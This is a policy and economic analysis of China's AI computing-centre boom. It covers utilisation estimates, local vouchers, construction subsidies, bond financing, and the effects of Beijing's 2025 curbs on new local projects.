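Even if the 80% figure were correct for the new local centres, it could not be applied to the whole country. State procurement in 2023 and 2024 came to about 27 billion yuan, which would buy roughly 110 EFLOPS at the price Longgang's platform paid for its first cluster. If 80% of that stood idle, about 90 EFLOPS would be wasted, or 12% of the roughly 750 EFLOPS that China had in March 2025. The true share could be a good deal higher, because this estimate leaves out private speculators and probably some of what local investment platforms spent. But it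 shows how thousands of idle chips in county data centres could coexist with a shortage at the big technology firms.

Reuters' figure of 20–30% appeared in an article about centres with local-government backing, and Reuters doesn't specify which measure its four sources meant. The figure also looks like a restatement of the 80% claim, since a centre that is 20% used is 80% unused. The sources may have known this from their own work, or they may have been repeating a common claim in the industry. It is safer to treat the two figures as overlapping evidence than as independent confirmation.

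The research institute of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, put average use at AI computing centres nationwide at about 30%. Both 观察者网 and 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, quote this estimate, but neither explains the method. The figure could mean that only 30% of chips had work, in which case most of the country's AI chips were standing idle, or that chips delivered 30% of their theoretical speed, in which case the centres were somewhat inefficient but might all have been fully booked.

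CAICT's figure for 2025 is the most useful because it uses a clear unit, the card-hour. 赛格大道 reports that Chinese centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours that year and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%.

A chip that is available all year supplies 8,760 card-hours, so about 434,000 chips would supply 3.8 billion. China as a whole had far more chips than that. CAICT put the country's AI computing at 788 EFLOPS in the middle of 2025, equivalent to about 788,000 H100s, and most chips in China are weaker than an H100. If the average chip had 0.7 times the computing power of an H100, as in Zhongwei, China would have had about 1.1 million chips. CAICT also cites an estimate from the market research firm IDC that buyers in China bought more than 2.7 million AI accelerator chips in 2024 alone.

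CAICT's total must therefore leave out a large part of the country's chips. The likeliest explanation is that it counts capacity offered to outside customers and omits what technology companies keep for themselves. If so, the 36.8% figure describes the rental market, where the local centres operate, and does not apply to Alibaba or ByteDance. The omission also suggests that the central government's knowledge was patchy, because an institute attached to MIIT could estimate unused hours, but apparently only for a minority of the chips.

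Card-hours also don't measure how hard a chip worked. If a customer rents a chip overnight but never starts the job, that probably still counts as eight card-hours of use. The 36.8% figure may therefore overstate how much computing the centres did.

Another reported figure is a national racking rate of about 58%, just under Beijing's 60% target. It is much higher than the other figures but does not contradict them, because it counts servers once they are installed in racks, whether or not they are in use. If it covers all data centres, as the target did, it also includes many ordinary ones. The rate was much lower in some places, including the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters.

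The lowest figure, a use rate below 5%, has the least to do with AI. Pan's article on the glut of AI data centres cites it from a State Information Center report on the public cloud. The rate is for ordinary processors (CPUs) in privately held servers, probably meaning machines that companies own and run for themselves, so it isn't evidence about AI chips. A company's payroll server does almost nothing at night, which is a standard argument for renting from a cloud provider instead.

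In 2025, centres that rented out AI computing in China probably left more than half of it unused, and many local ones did much worse. Most of the headlines made broader claims. The evidence doesn't support the claim that most of China's AI chips were idle, or 赛格大道's opening claim that more than half of the country's 500-odd centres stand empty. An average utilisation of 36.8% could mean that some centres are full and others empty, or that every centre is about a third full.

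### A thousand-chip centre in the west

观察者网, citing the newspaper 科技日报, reports that an unnamed western city built an AI computing centre on the scale of a thousand chips. Less than half of its rack capacity was filled, and the installed servers were less than 30% used. The centre still cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run.

If the thousand chips were the planned total, fewer than 500 had arrived. Those were less than 30% used, so the centre did the work of fewer than 150 chips running constantly, or under 15% of its planned capacity.

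If 150 chips ran all year, they would provide about 1.3 million card-hours, at a running cost of at least 23 yuan per card-hour. An H100 rented for about 13 yuan an hour in early 2025, and a small western centre was unlikely to have anything better. The city would have lost at least 10 yuan on every card-hour it sold, not counting the cost of the building and the chips.

The description is slightly ambiguous, and the thousand chips may all have been installed in a hall with room for twice as many. In that case, up to 300 chips' worth of capacity was in use, and the running cost was at least 11 yuan per hour used. The centre could just about have covered its running costs by charging H100 prices, but it would have earned almost nothing towards its construction.

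To cover 30 million yuan at H100 prices, a centre has to keep about 270 chips rented out all year, or 27% of the total if it has a thousand working chips. So even a fairly empty centre may be worth keeping open once the city has paid for it, provided its chips are installed and it can charge the going rate. This may help explain why so many centres stayed open with few customers.

This is only one centre, and a newspaper picked it because it was bad. The good cases in CAICT's study were also hand-picked. CAICT reports that an AI and supercomputing centre in Ningbo, a rich port city south of Shanghai, had been more than 80% used since it opened in January 2023. Lichuan's centre is on CAICT's list of model projects for 2025. We can't infer much about average use from either kind of case, but together they fit CAICT's finding that use varied enormously between centres.

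### Did the idle centres fill up?

Demand for AI grew extremely fast after the bust. According to official figures in CAICT's 2026 report, China's daily token use rose from about 100 billion at the start of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, about 1,400 times the starting level. The need for chips also grew, but much less, because better software and smaller models reduced the computing needed for each token.

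Most of this new work seems to have gone to a few large companies. CAICT's report puts Doubao, ByteDance's family of models, at more than 120 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If that figure and the national total count the same thing, ByteDance handled about six-sevenths of the total. It may have rented some of the chips from other owners, but a company of that size wants large, uniform clusters, so a county centre with a few hundred mixed chips would be of little use to it.

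Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told 中国证券报 in June 2026 that the large firms were short of chips. The worldwide rental market had tightened too. SemiAnalysis found that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026, and that H100 rents had recovered. Chinese owners of H100s probably benefited, but it is much less certain that owners of weaker or unfamiliar chips did.

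The number of centres kept rising. By June 2026 China had more than 500 in use and nearly 400 under construction or planned, according to official figures that 赛格大道 cites. The country's total AI computing grew by a factor of 2.5 in the year to March 2026. If 30% of it was in use at the start of that year, the share in use would have had to reach 72% by the end to keep the idle amount from growing.

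Nationwide use may really have risen a lot, because much of the new capacity belonged to companies that badly needed it, but there is no sign of such a rise in the local centres. In September 2026, 赛格大道 described a computing park in the west where overall use was below 50% and a new hall, designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, had a racking rate below 20%. The park was losing tens of millions of yuan a year. Two months earlier, 观察者网 had reported that low use at many new local centres was a real problem, even as good chips remained scarce.

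Nobody has published the same measure for the same group of centres in both 2024 and 2026, so it is impossible to calculate how much their use improved. The 30% figure that Chinese writers were still quoting in September 2026 has no clear date, and the 36.8% figure is for 2025. The evidence suggests that idle capacity became a smaller share of China's computing power, mainly because the rest of that computing power grew so quickly, while many of the local centres built during the boom stayed largely empty.

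## Local subsidies and borrowing for computing centres

Local governments kept launching AI computing centres while many existing ones had few customers. China had 458 tenders for such projects in 2024, according to 赛格大道, and some of the plans came from counties. Dong'e county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. At the price Longgang's platform paid for its first phase, that would buy about 6,100 PFLOPS. 第一财经's *武汉拟发1亿元“算力券” 让算力像水电一样用得起* (2026) reported that the whole city of Wuhan had just under 6,000 in June 2026.

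### Do officials build to win promotion?

A common explanation is that Chinese officials compete for promotion. The Communist Party decides their careers, so leaders of the same rank try to outdo one another on economic results. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, if their provinces did better economically.

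Later work has mostly gone against this. Su and Tao, in *Meritocracy or Patronage?*, studied provincial officials from 1978 to 2020 and found that economic performance did not improve their chances of promotion, but having worked with central leaders did. Provincial studies have few observations, as Yao and Zhang point out, so it's risky to rely on any one of them.

The evidence on city leaders is no better, although there are many more of them. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) quotes the economist Michael Wiebe, who reanalysed the best-published studies of city leaders and found that their results disappear under reasonable changes to the statistical model. In *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, Pang, Keng and Zhang studied how leaders behave rather than who gets promoted, and found that competition for promotion had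 no significant effect on behaviour.

So promotion competition is a weak explanation for the computing boom, especially since cities, districts and counties backed so many of the idle centres. Pang and colleagues also did not find that officials work harder when competition is stiffer, as they should if they believe in the contest, even if it doesn't exist.

One defensible explanation is that officials build what they can report. 赛格大道 argues that Beijing asked for a capability, computing power that foreign governments can't cut off, and that local governments turned it into a construction target. Officials can report a computing centre's investment total, number of racks and opening ceremony. The pattern isn't unique to AI. 赛格大道 cites a count of cities' latest five-year plans in which 119 cities named AI as a priority and 257 named the "low-altitude economy" of drones and small aircraft.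 China has 293 prefecture-level cities.

Local governments also have financial reasons to build computing centres, apart from officials' careers. *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026), an editorial in 第一财经, lists a share of the tax revenue and a contribution to local GDP. Construction adds to GDP in the year it happens, whether or not customers come later.

### Targets in PFLOPS, income in card-hours

赛格大道 writes that local officials are accountable for investment, the number of racks, computing capacity in PFLOPS and progress against the plan. Operators care about card-hours sold, cluster reliability and the cost of processing a million tokens. A local government can therefore meet its target even if the centre loses money.

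Under the 2025 public draft of Chongqing's plan, 重庆市大数据发展局's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, the AI computing that the city can dispatch would grow from 30,000 PFLOPS in 2025 to 50,000 in 2026 and 110,000 in 2027. Three-quarters of the increase would come in the last year. The final version of June 2026 lowers the target to 100,000.

The draft sets nine other numerical targets, including registered AI models, datasets and the share of green power. None measures how much of the computing power is in use or how much it earns. The closest is a target to raise the number of firms that use computing from 2,000 to 10,000, but a firm that rents one chip for an afternoon may count as much as one that rents thousands. The draft also calls for computing projects to earn enough to cover their costs, but sets no numerical target for this. It requires each of the city's dozens of districts and counties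 to set its own targets.

Existing machines count towards Chongqing's target of 80,000 PFLOPS once the city can dispatch them, so not all of that capacity has to be new.

Jinhua, a smaller city in Zhejiang, aims to have a centre with 10,000 chips and a city-wide total of 4,500 PFLOPS by 2027, under its *金华市推动人工智能创新发展行动方案* (2025). Even if that centre held all of the city's computing power, its chips would average only 0.45 times the computing power of an H100. CAICT's rule of thumb for training a large general model was 10,000 *high-end* chips, so Jinhua could reach 10,000 chips and still be unable to train one.

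### Computing vouchers

A computing voucher pays part of a firm's bill for rented computing power, so the operator gets the money only if somebody rents the chips. The economist Sheng Songcheng and two co-authors give some yearly amounts for vouchers and construction subsidies: 100 million yuan in Beijing, 129 million in Shenzhen and 50 million in Hubei province (盛, 汪 and 龙, 2026, *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*).

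The Beijing figure probably understates what the capital spends. It matches the budget of a single development zone, Yizhuang, whose voucher terms are in *经开区2025年下半年“算力券”办事指南*. The city government also issues its own vouchers. *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025) describes those for large users, and 北京青年报's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026) describes those for small ones. Shanghai's vouchers are more generous, according to its *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025).

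| Voucher | Terms |
| --- | --- |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 600 million yuan in total. The city pays up to 30% of the rent; city and district together can pay up to 100% for one year |
| Yizhuang zone, Beijing, 2025 | 100 million yuan a year. The zone pays up to 30% of the bill, to a maximum of 20 million yuan per firm |
| City of Beijing, large users, 2025 | Only for projects that spend at least 20 million yuan on AI computing, or 80 million in two of the three categories |
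| City of Beijing, small firms, 2026 | Up to 25% of a contract, to a maximum of 200,000 yuan a year, or 500,000 for firms in approved incubators |
| Wuhan, planned in June 2026 | 100 million yuan in total, open to universities, companies and individual founders |

These sums are small compared with the surplus. If Shanghai spent all 600 million yuan at the 30% rate, its vouchers would subsidise 2 billion yuan of rent. At the early 2025 H100 price of about 13 yuan an hour, that would rent roughly 154 million card-hours. CAICT's figures imply that about 2.4 billion card-hours went unused nationwide in 2025, so the vouchers would cover about 6% of them. The actual reduction in the surplus would be smaller, because some firms would have rented the chips anyway.

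Subsidies for large users are especially likely to go to companies that would have paid the full price. To qualify for one category of Beijing's 2025 voucher, a company had to run a platform that processed at least a trillion tokens a day, about 1% of the national total at the end of that year. A company of that size would have rented chips without the voucher. Beijing loosened the terms in 2026, and *算力券政策申报说明* (2026) keeps the 20 million yuan minimum for only one of four categories.

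The new voucher for small firms looks better targeted. A firm that gets the basic maximum of 200,000 yuan has an 800,000 yuan contract, which at the same price would rent about seven H100s for a year. That's far too few to train a large model, but it would help a start-up adapt an existing one. Hubei moved in the same direction in September 2026, when it raised its subsidy rate and let firms spend vouchers on models and tokens as well as raw computing power, according to 第一财经's *湖北：发放“算力券”提升补贴比例* (2026).

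A city can also use vouchers to support its own computing centre. Beijing requires the supplier and the applicant to be unrelated, with no shared ownership, directors or profits, which stops a company from renting chips to itself and claiming the subsidy. But such a rule wouldn't stop a city from paying an unrelated start-up to rent from the city's own investment platform. The platform would then report a paying customer whose payment came partly from the city.

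Some of the money may also come from the central government. Shanghai offers to recommend applicants for a national voucher, and a draft district-level scheme in the Beijing suburbs, *北京城市副中心关于支持“人工智能+”创新发展的若干措施*, would do the same.

### Construction grants, land and electricity

Builders receive construction grants whether or not their centres have customers. Shanghai offers up to 10% of the cost of installing "independent" computing equipment, which broadly means Chinese technology. For a project like Longgang's, with a total cost of 2.2 billion yuan, the grant could be as much as 220 million yuan.

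An electricity discount of 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour is worth less to a computing centre than the 10% grant. A 10,000 PFLOPS centre that draws about 21 megawatts all year would save 18 million yuan a year. The savings would take twelve years to match the grant, which is longer than the chips will last. Some local governments offer bigger discounts to centres that use Chinese chips.

Local governments also compete on land and overall price. Gansu's 2022 ban on cheap land and tax breaks for new data centres outside Qingyang suggests that other cities in the province were offering them, or wanted to. Hangzhou wrote in its draft *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案* (2025) that it aimed to be the cheapest place in the country for computing. If many cities have the same goal, most will fail to reach it, and the companies that rent the chips will benefit from the lower prices.

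### Borrowing through local platforms

Most of a centre's funding has to come from sources other than grants, such as borrowing by local investment platforms. 盛 and colleagues estimate that governments and their platforms make up about 35% of investors in computing. These platforms often have a background in construction. 文 and 王 report that Longgang's platform also prepares land, develops property and handles demolition. It knows how to construct buildings and find tenants, but an operator of AI chips needs other expertise too.

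Longgang's first phase cost 488 million yuan for 2,000 PFLOPS. If the platform had borrowed the whole sum and repaid it in equal parts over five years, it would owe about 98 million yuan a year before interest. Fully rented at H100 prices, the cluster would earn 228 million a year, so it would have to sell 43% of its card-hours to cover the repayments, before paying for power, staff or interest. At the 36.8% that CAICT found for 2025, it would earn 84 million, less than the repayments. These loan terms are hypothetical, and Longgang may well do better than average because it is in a city full of technology companies.

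A ten-year loan would halve the yearly repayment, but the platform would still be paying for the chips long after they became obsolete. *重视算力网投资效益* (崔 and 刘, 2026), an article in *Economic Daily*, recommends long loans for the halls and shorter loans or leases for the chips, with repayments that fit the equipment's useful life and the customers' contracts. It also advises lenders to check records of actual use and payment, which suggests that some do not already do so.

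The 第一财经 editorial criticises the platforms for investing in AI computing as if it were mature infrastructure with a dependable rent, when demand and chips were both changing quickly. 金融界's *学习时报：算力供给要避免“一哄而上”* (2026) summarises a similar warning from *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. *Study Times* wrote that many places had rushed to secure an "entry ticket" to the industry and bought low- and mid-range chips without checking who would use them. If the centres fail commercially, local state companies could face years of debt pressure.

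Some platforms have a user from the start. 文 and 王 report that Yunnan's transport investment group built a data centre, a backup centre and 35 small sites near its roads to support its own highway business. These facilities mostly do ordinary computing.

### Special-purpose bonds and document no. 52

Beijing was criticising the rush into computing centres while making it easier to pay for them. Within quotas set by the central government, local governments issue special-purpose bonds for public projects that should earn enough to repay them. In December 2024 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, changed the rules for these bonds in document no. 52. According to 盛 and colleagues, the document added computing equipment and its supporting facilities to the list of areas where bond money can serve as project capital.

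Project capital is the part of a project's cost that the owner must provide before borrowing the rest. If lenders require the owner to provide 20%, one yuan of bond money used as capital can support four yuan of loans, and the owner's stake is then also borrowed.

盛 and colleagues also stress that the document raised the cap on the share of bond proceeds that local governments could use as capital from 25% to 30%. This probably mattered little. Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) cites analysts who found that local governments had used less than 10% of the proceeds this way from 2020 to 2024, so the old cap wasn't holding many of them back. The more important changes were the addition of computing to the list and the simpler approvals that Wang describes in *Localities get more say with special bonds* (2024).

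The same document bans using the bonds for official buildings, vanity projects and theme parks, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024). An empty computing centre is much like a vanity project, but computing was on the approved list.

Beijing does not seem to have had a single policy. In April 2024 an expert from the NDRC's information centre warned of a glut. In July the NDRC and other agencies told cities with half-empty data centres not to plan large new ones, and in December the State Council's office offered cities a new way to finance them. The December document covered many industries and was meant to support the economy, so its drafters may not have thought much about idle chips. Even so, a city that used bonds for a computing centre was doing what Beijing had just invited it to do, so its decision to build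 is poor evidence that local governments ignore orders.

It's hard to tell how much extra building the document caused. State procurement counted by Reuters continued at about the same pace in the first half of 2025 as in 2024. This is evidence against a sudden surge, although procurement records may miss much of what platforms bought.

More central support followed in April 2026, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, named computing as one of six national networks to plan and build, alongside water, electricity, communications, underground pipes and logistics. Zhu Keli, who runs a research institute, estimated in *加快构建全国一体化算力网* that investment in the six networks and related fields would exceed 7 trillion yuan that year. By October the finance ministry had set aside 250 billion yuan of special-purpose bonds for projects including the six networks, according to 中财网's *财政部5500亿限额落地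 算力+重点工程双主线加速* (2026). Computing's share of that money is unclear.

State-owned Bank of China also promised at least 300 billion yuan of financing by 2030 for 100 major AI computing centres, with guidance from MIIT and the central bank. 证券时报's *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (2026) reports this alongside an estimate, quoted by the NDRC, of 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network over the same five-year plan. It adds that officials now want to see customers' orders before they approve new projects. If they keep to that, the new funding should lead to fewer empty centres than before.

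### The fair-competition rules

The State Council's Regulation on Fair Competition Review, which took effect in August 2024, could have restrained the subsidies. It requires officials to check new policies for harm to competition and forbids them to give particular companies subsidies, tax breaks or cheap land without a basis in law or the State Council's approval. *中国反垄断执法年度报告 (2024)*, the competition authority's annual report, describes the regulation as part of a campaign against local protectionism. The implementing measures of April 2025, *公平竞争审查条例实施办法*, also cover investment promotion and agreements with individual firms, which a county would typically use to attract a data centre.

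There seems to be no published case of officials applying these rules to computing power. In September 2026 the market regulator named seven cases in which local authorities had restricted competition, its second batch that year. MLex's *China names seven local competition-restriction cases involving market access* (2026) lists cases in pharmaceuticals, coal sales, funeral services, waste collection and internet cafés. In some cases, the authorities had demanded that companies register locally. Beijing's small-firm voucher has a similar but milder condition, requiring suppliers to have a base for providing AI computing in the Beijing area.

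Computing subsidies may be hard to challenge under the regulation. A voucher that any qualifying firm can claim is less selective than a payment to one company. The regulation also allows exceptions for national security and technological progress, and a local government could claim either for AI chips. Shanghai appears to have the rules in mind. In August 2026 it promised to keep subsidising computing "according to law" and encouraged universities and state firms to use privately built centres too (第一财经, *上海：依法依规开展算力补贴*, 2026).

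### The case for subsidies and early building

The best argument for vouchers is that small firms can't afford to experiment without them. Another *Economic Daily* article, *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), proposes that governments subsidise users instead of builders, so that customers decide which centres survive. This makes sense for chips that are already idle, because an extra hour on one costs little more than electricity. Even a customer paying half price can leave the operator better off.

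Building ahead of demand is harder to defend, but not foolish. *谋算力也应提效能* (孟, 2026), a *People's Daily* commentary, points out that China built its power system somewhat ahead of need and that data centres now benefit from it. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* compares idle centres with the optical fibre that American companies laid in the 1990s. By some estimates, 85–95% of that fibre was unused after the dot-com crash, but it later carried traffic for Google and Netflix.

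Unused fibre stays usable for decades, but 盛 and colleagues say AI equipment loses its value in three to five years. At that rate, each year without customers at Longgang's first phase would cost a fifth to a third of the 488 million yuan, if nearly all of it was spent on equipment. The comparison with fibre works much better for the hall and the power connection. A city preparing for future demand could build those early and buy the chips when customers signed up, but it would have fewer PFLOPS to report until then.

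### Sheng's warning about property

For years Chinese local governments relied partly on revenue from land sales. 盛 and colleagues argue that many now hope AI infrastructure will take over that role, but that it can't. Property and its suppliers employed tens of millions of people, while a thousand-chip centre needs a few dozen workers. New flats need furniture and appliances, but a data centre creates hardly any such local spending. Land sales and property taxes brought in money that governments could spend again, whereas a subsidised centre with few customers keeps using up public money.

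This argument is convincing about the centre itself, but it leaves out the companies that cheap computing might attract or help to grow. A city like Shenzhen is presumably paying for computing to gain those companies. A remote county has much less reason to expect them, because customers can rent its chips without moving there.

盛 and colleagues want Beijing to monitor utilisation in each area and issue a yellow warning if it falls below 40% and a red one if it falls below 30%. Either warning would suspend approvals for new centres and reduce the area's bond quota for the following year. 盛 and colleagues also want Beijing to hold officials to account for wasting money on building and to reward places that cancel bad projects early.

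The effect of the warnings and freezes depends on which kind of utilisation the government measures. By CAICT's card-hour figure, the country's whole rental market would have received a yellow warning in 2025. An area-wide freeze could also block a company with a full order book because the city's own centre nearby was empty. Local governments could raise the utilisation figure without finding real customers, for example by giving computing time to universities or handing out more vouchers.

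Cutting bond quotas would be easier to enforce than freezing approvals, because Beijing hands out the quotas itself. It would restrict the cities and platforms that 盛 and colleagues are most worried about, but not a private company or state telecoms firm that builds with its own money.

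## Beijing's curbs on new projects in 2025 and the building that followed

In 2025 Beijing began pressing local governments to be more selective about computing projects. It introduced these curbs over about eight months, and none was a law.

| When | Restraint | Form | Known penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 20 March 2025 | Closer scrutiny of newly planned data-centre projects | Unpublished instruction | None |
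| By July 2025 | Local governments may not take part in small computing projects | Unpublished instruction | None |
| By July 2025 | New projects need a purchase agreement and a minimum utilisation | Unpublished requirement, levels unknown | The project fails its review |
| July 2025 | Xi Jinping asks whether every province should develop AI and computing | Speech | None |
| August 2025 | The NDRC warns against a rush into AI | Remarks at a news conference | None |
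| November 2025 | Large new facilities belong in the hub clusters, "in principle" | Policy direction, reported in the press after an NDRC briefing | Possibly a failed energy review |

### The unpublished instructions

The first three restraints are known from a single Reuters article, published on 25 July 2025. It cited two people familiar with the matter and a document, and reported that the NDRC had begun a nationwide assessment of data centres, which had already led to the closer scrutiny and the ban on small local projects. The article doesn't define "small", and the NDRC did not respond to a request for comment.

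The purchase agreement would show that a customer had promised to buy computing power before the centre went ahead. Reuters' source for this requirement gave no details of the thresholds. The minimum utilisation is harder to interpret, because an unbuilt centre has no utilisation. The NDRC would have to rely on the builder's forecast or on how busy existing centres nearby were.

Official documents confirm that Beijing was reviewing the sector. Shanghai's *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed on a joint order from the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA to count computing centres, including those that firms were only planning. It warned that the city would hold firms accountable for false figures. This warning covered only misreporting, so a firm that honestly reported an unnecessary centre would face no penalty under it.

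The purchase-agreement requirement seems to have lasted, since 证券时报 reported in 2026 that officials wanted to see customers' orders before approving new projects. It is less certain that the ban on small projects held. Guidance rumoured in July 2026 would bar local governments from the smallest data centres, and much of it would have been unnecessary if the ban was already working. Perhaps the 2025 ban was a stopgap until a formal rule was ready, or perhaps the new guidance simply set a numerical limit for "small".

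### What Xi and the NDRC said in public

At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, Xi said local governments always proposed AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The *People's Daily* put the remark on its front page, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025).

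Computing was one target of a wider campaign against overcapacity. Chinascope's *Xi Jinping Unusually Criticized Local Governments for Over-Focusing on “New Energy” and AI* reports that Premier Li Qiang had complained of "disorderly competition" in electric vehicles, and that a Party economic commission wanted to regulate local investment. Chinascope also cites analysts who attribute the local rush to Beijing's own call for "new productive forces", a term Xi coined.

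A question from Xi probably worries provincial leaders more than most written rules do. But this question set no limit and named no province, so each leader could believe that theirs was among the provinces that should carry on building.

The NDRC's warning on 29 August was no more specific. Zhang Kailin, deputy head of its innovation department, told reporters that the government would prevent disorderly competition and a follow-the-crowd approach. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the NDRC didn't say which part of the AI sector needed restraint.

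At the same briefing, officials promised more support. Nurmamat reports in *China doubles down on AI* that the NDRC would keep issuing vouchers for computing power, and Tan and Ouyang (2025) report in *AI set for greater policy support* that the government would invest more in major AI projects. Three days earlier, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, the State Council had set out to expand the supply of computing power. A local official could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted more computing power and fewer bad projects, and few officials think their own project is a bad one.

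The NDRC also gives this warning about other industries. 京报网's *“防止盲目跟风”，听懂国家发改委的屡屡提醒* (2026) lists similar statements about humanoid robots in late 2025 and the robot industry in August 2026. Officials have heard such warnings often enough to treat them as routine.

The November 2025 principle was firmer than the July 2024 plan, which had said only that large new computing facilities should go "preferentially" in the hub clusters. After an NDRC briefing, China Energy News reported in *多措并举推动算力产业节能降碳* (2025) that they must in principle go there. It added that Beijing would speed up the merging or closing of small, scattered and inefficient facilities and apply stricter energy reviews to new ones.

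The energy review could help enforce this principle, but under rules like Zhejiang's, the local government that wants a centre may also decide whether the centre passes. The phrase "in principle" also allows exceptions.

The curbs barred local governments from taking part in small projects anywhere and required large projects to go in the clusters. A city outside a cluster could build almost nothing itself, so strict enforcement would have ended local-government building in most of China.

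### Did the curbs cause the cancellations?

Reuters found that local governments cancelled 11 data-centre projects in 2023, about one a month, and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, or nearly six a month.

The March rule probably can't explain most of the cancellations, because about 14 of the 18 months had passed before 20 March 2025. If the cancellations were evenly spread, nearly 80 of the first 100 came before the rule. They may have been concentrated after March, but there is no published monthly breakdown.

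The closer scrutiny also applied to projects planned after 20 March. Such a project could appear in Reuters' count of cancellations only if it was planned and dropped within about four months. If the rule worked well, it would mainly stop local governments from proposing projects, which a count of cancellations would not measure.

There were also many more projects to cancel. State procurement was about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 and 37.1 billion from the start of 2024 to July 2025. Cancellations rose from 11 to 100 between the same periods, but fell from 4.6 to about 2.7 per billion yuan. This is a crude comparison, partly because some of the projects cancelled in 2024 would have begun in 2023. Still, cancellations rose more slowly than spending, so the increase doesn't show that local governments had lost their enthusiasm.

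Reuters treats the cancellations as a sign that local governments were worried about returns. That explanation fits the timing better than the March rule does, because H100 rental prices had already fallen sharply by March 2025. Projects kept failing for lack of money after that. According to 赛格大道, the company 农尚环境 halted all work at a computing centre in Guangzhou early in 2026 because its funding had collapsed and shareholders had not paid in their capital.

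Spending is better evidence of the curbs' effect than cancellations are. State procurement totalled 12.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about the same pace as in 2024, when the full-year total was 24.7 billion. But most of the 2025 money went to Xinjiang, leaving less than 6.2 billion for the rest of China, or at most about 12 billion at an annual rate. Unless Xinjiang already took a large share in 2024, state spending in the rest of the country slowed a lot even though the national total kept pace.

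That slowdown is the best sign that something restrained local governments in 2025. But it may have started before March, and either the curbs or the glut would have caused it.

### What local governments built next

By June 2026 China had nearly 400 AI computing centres planned or under construction, according to 赛格大道, which attributes the figure to the NDA. At the end of 2024, about 350 of the projects launched in the previous two years were unfinished. The two counts may use different definitions, but the number of unfinished projects seems to have grown in those 18 months, even though many centres had opened and local governments had cancelled others.

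Most of the 400 were probably planned after the March 2025 rule, though some may be older projects that have stalled. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. A project planned before the rule would therefore usually have opened by the middle of 2026 if it had not stalled.

Total capacity grew even faster than the number of centres. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) puts AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177% in a year. China added about 1,400 EFLOPS in the twelve months after the first curbs, nearly twice the capacity it had when the curbs began. But Beijing had not tried to cap the total, and much of the growth came from large technology firms, so the increase is weak evidence of whether local governments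 obeyed.

Individual local projects are a better test. The table lists four that were in the news in the summer of 2026. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes the first two, and 赛格大道 describes the others.

| Place | Project | Stage in July 2026 | Inside a national cluster? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shatian, a town in Dongguan, Guangdong | 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, due by 2030 | Announced | No |
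| Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang | 5 billion yuan centre with 15,000 PFLOPS, later to double | First phase open | Yes |
| Qingyang, a city in Gansu | 5.1 billion yuan centre, with 8,860 racks in the first phase | Construction started | Yes |
| Jinan, capital of Shandong | City computing network, planned to the standard of a 100,000-chip cluster | Under way | No |

Jiashan's data centre is very large for a county, but the 2022 hub plan called for a large centre there. The first phase alone has two and a half times as much computing power as the whole city of Wuhan reported in June 2026. Jiashan borders Shanghai and belongs to the Yangtze River Delta cluster, along with Qingpu in Shanghai and Wujiang in Suzhou.

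Qingyang is also a cluster, so the new centre follows the plan, although racks there were mostly empty in 2025. The builder designed the first phase for 100,000 chips. If those were as powerful as Zhongwei's, they would provide about 70,000 PFLOPS. At the price Longgang's platform paid, the 5.1 billion yuan budget would buy only about 21,000 PFLOPS, so it probably leaves out most of the chips. If so, the builder is putting up halls and power connections for tenants to fill, and will lose less if they don't come.

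Jinan's 100,000-chip project conflicts most clearly with Beijing's policy. Shandong, Jinan's province, is outside the hub regions, and the city's own investment platform is building the project. It is too large to fall under the ban on small projects, but the November principle reserved this sort of facility for the designated clusters. The city government could argue that the network will serve its own province, which the July 2024 plan allowed. It may also have permission that it hasn't published.

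Shatian is in Guangdong, a hub province, but the province's cluster is in Shaoguan, in the far north, while Shatian is in Dongguan, near the southern coast. The park's budget is about four times the total state procurement Reuters found nationwide for 2024. For now, the park is better evidence of what Dongguan's officials think they can safely announce than of what they will build.

Smaller places also kept encouraging construction in 2025. In June, three months after the new scrutiny began, Chongqing's Yuzhong district offered companies up to 2 million yuan each to build computing facilities there, under its *渝中区促进算力经济高质量发展若干政策（试行）* (2025). This probably didn't break the ban, because the companies would invest their own money and the district would only reward them. The maximum grant is also small, about 0.4% of the cost of Longgang's first phase.

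In November, four months after Xi asked his question, 文 and 王 were still describing local investment platforms as active participants in the computing boom. The same month, Meishan, a city next to Chengdu, launched a drive to become a "smart cloud city". An article on the National Bureau of Statistics' website (2026) praised the city for racing into AI computing and developing new productive forces.

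Chongqing is a possible exception. It published a draft plan two months after Xi's remark, then trimmed the 2027 computing target in the final version of June 2026. But it also halved the target for AI applications, from 200 "scenarios" to 100. Xi had not asked for fewer applications, so Chongqing was probably just making its plan more realistic.

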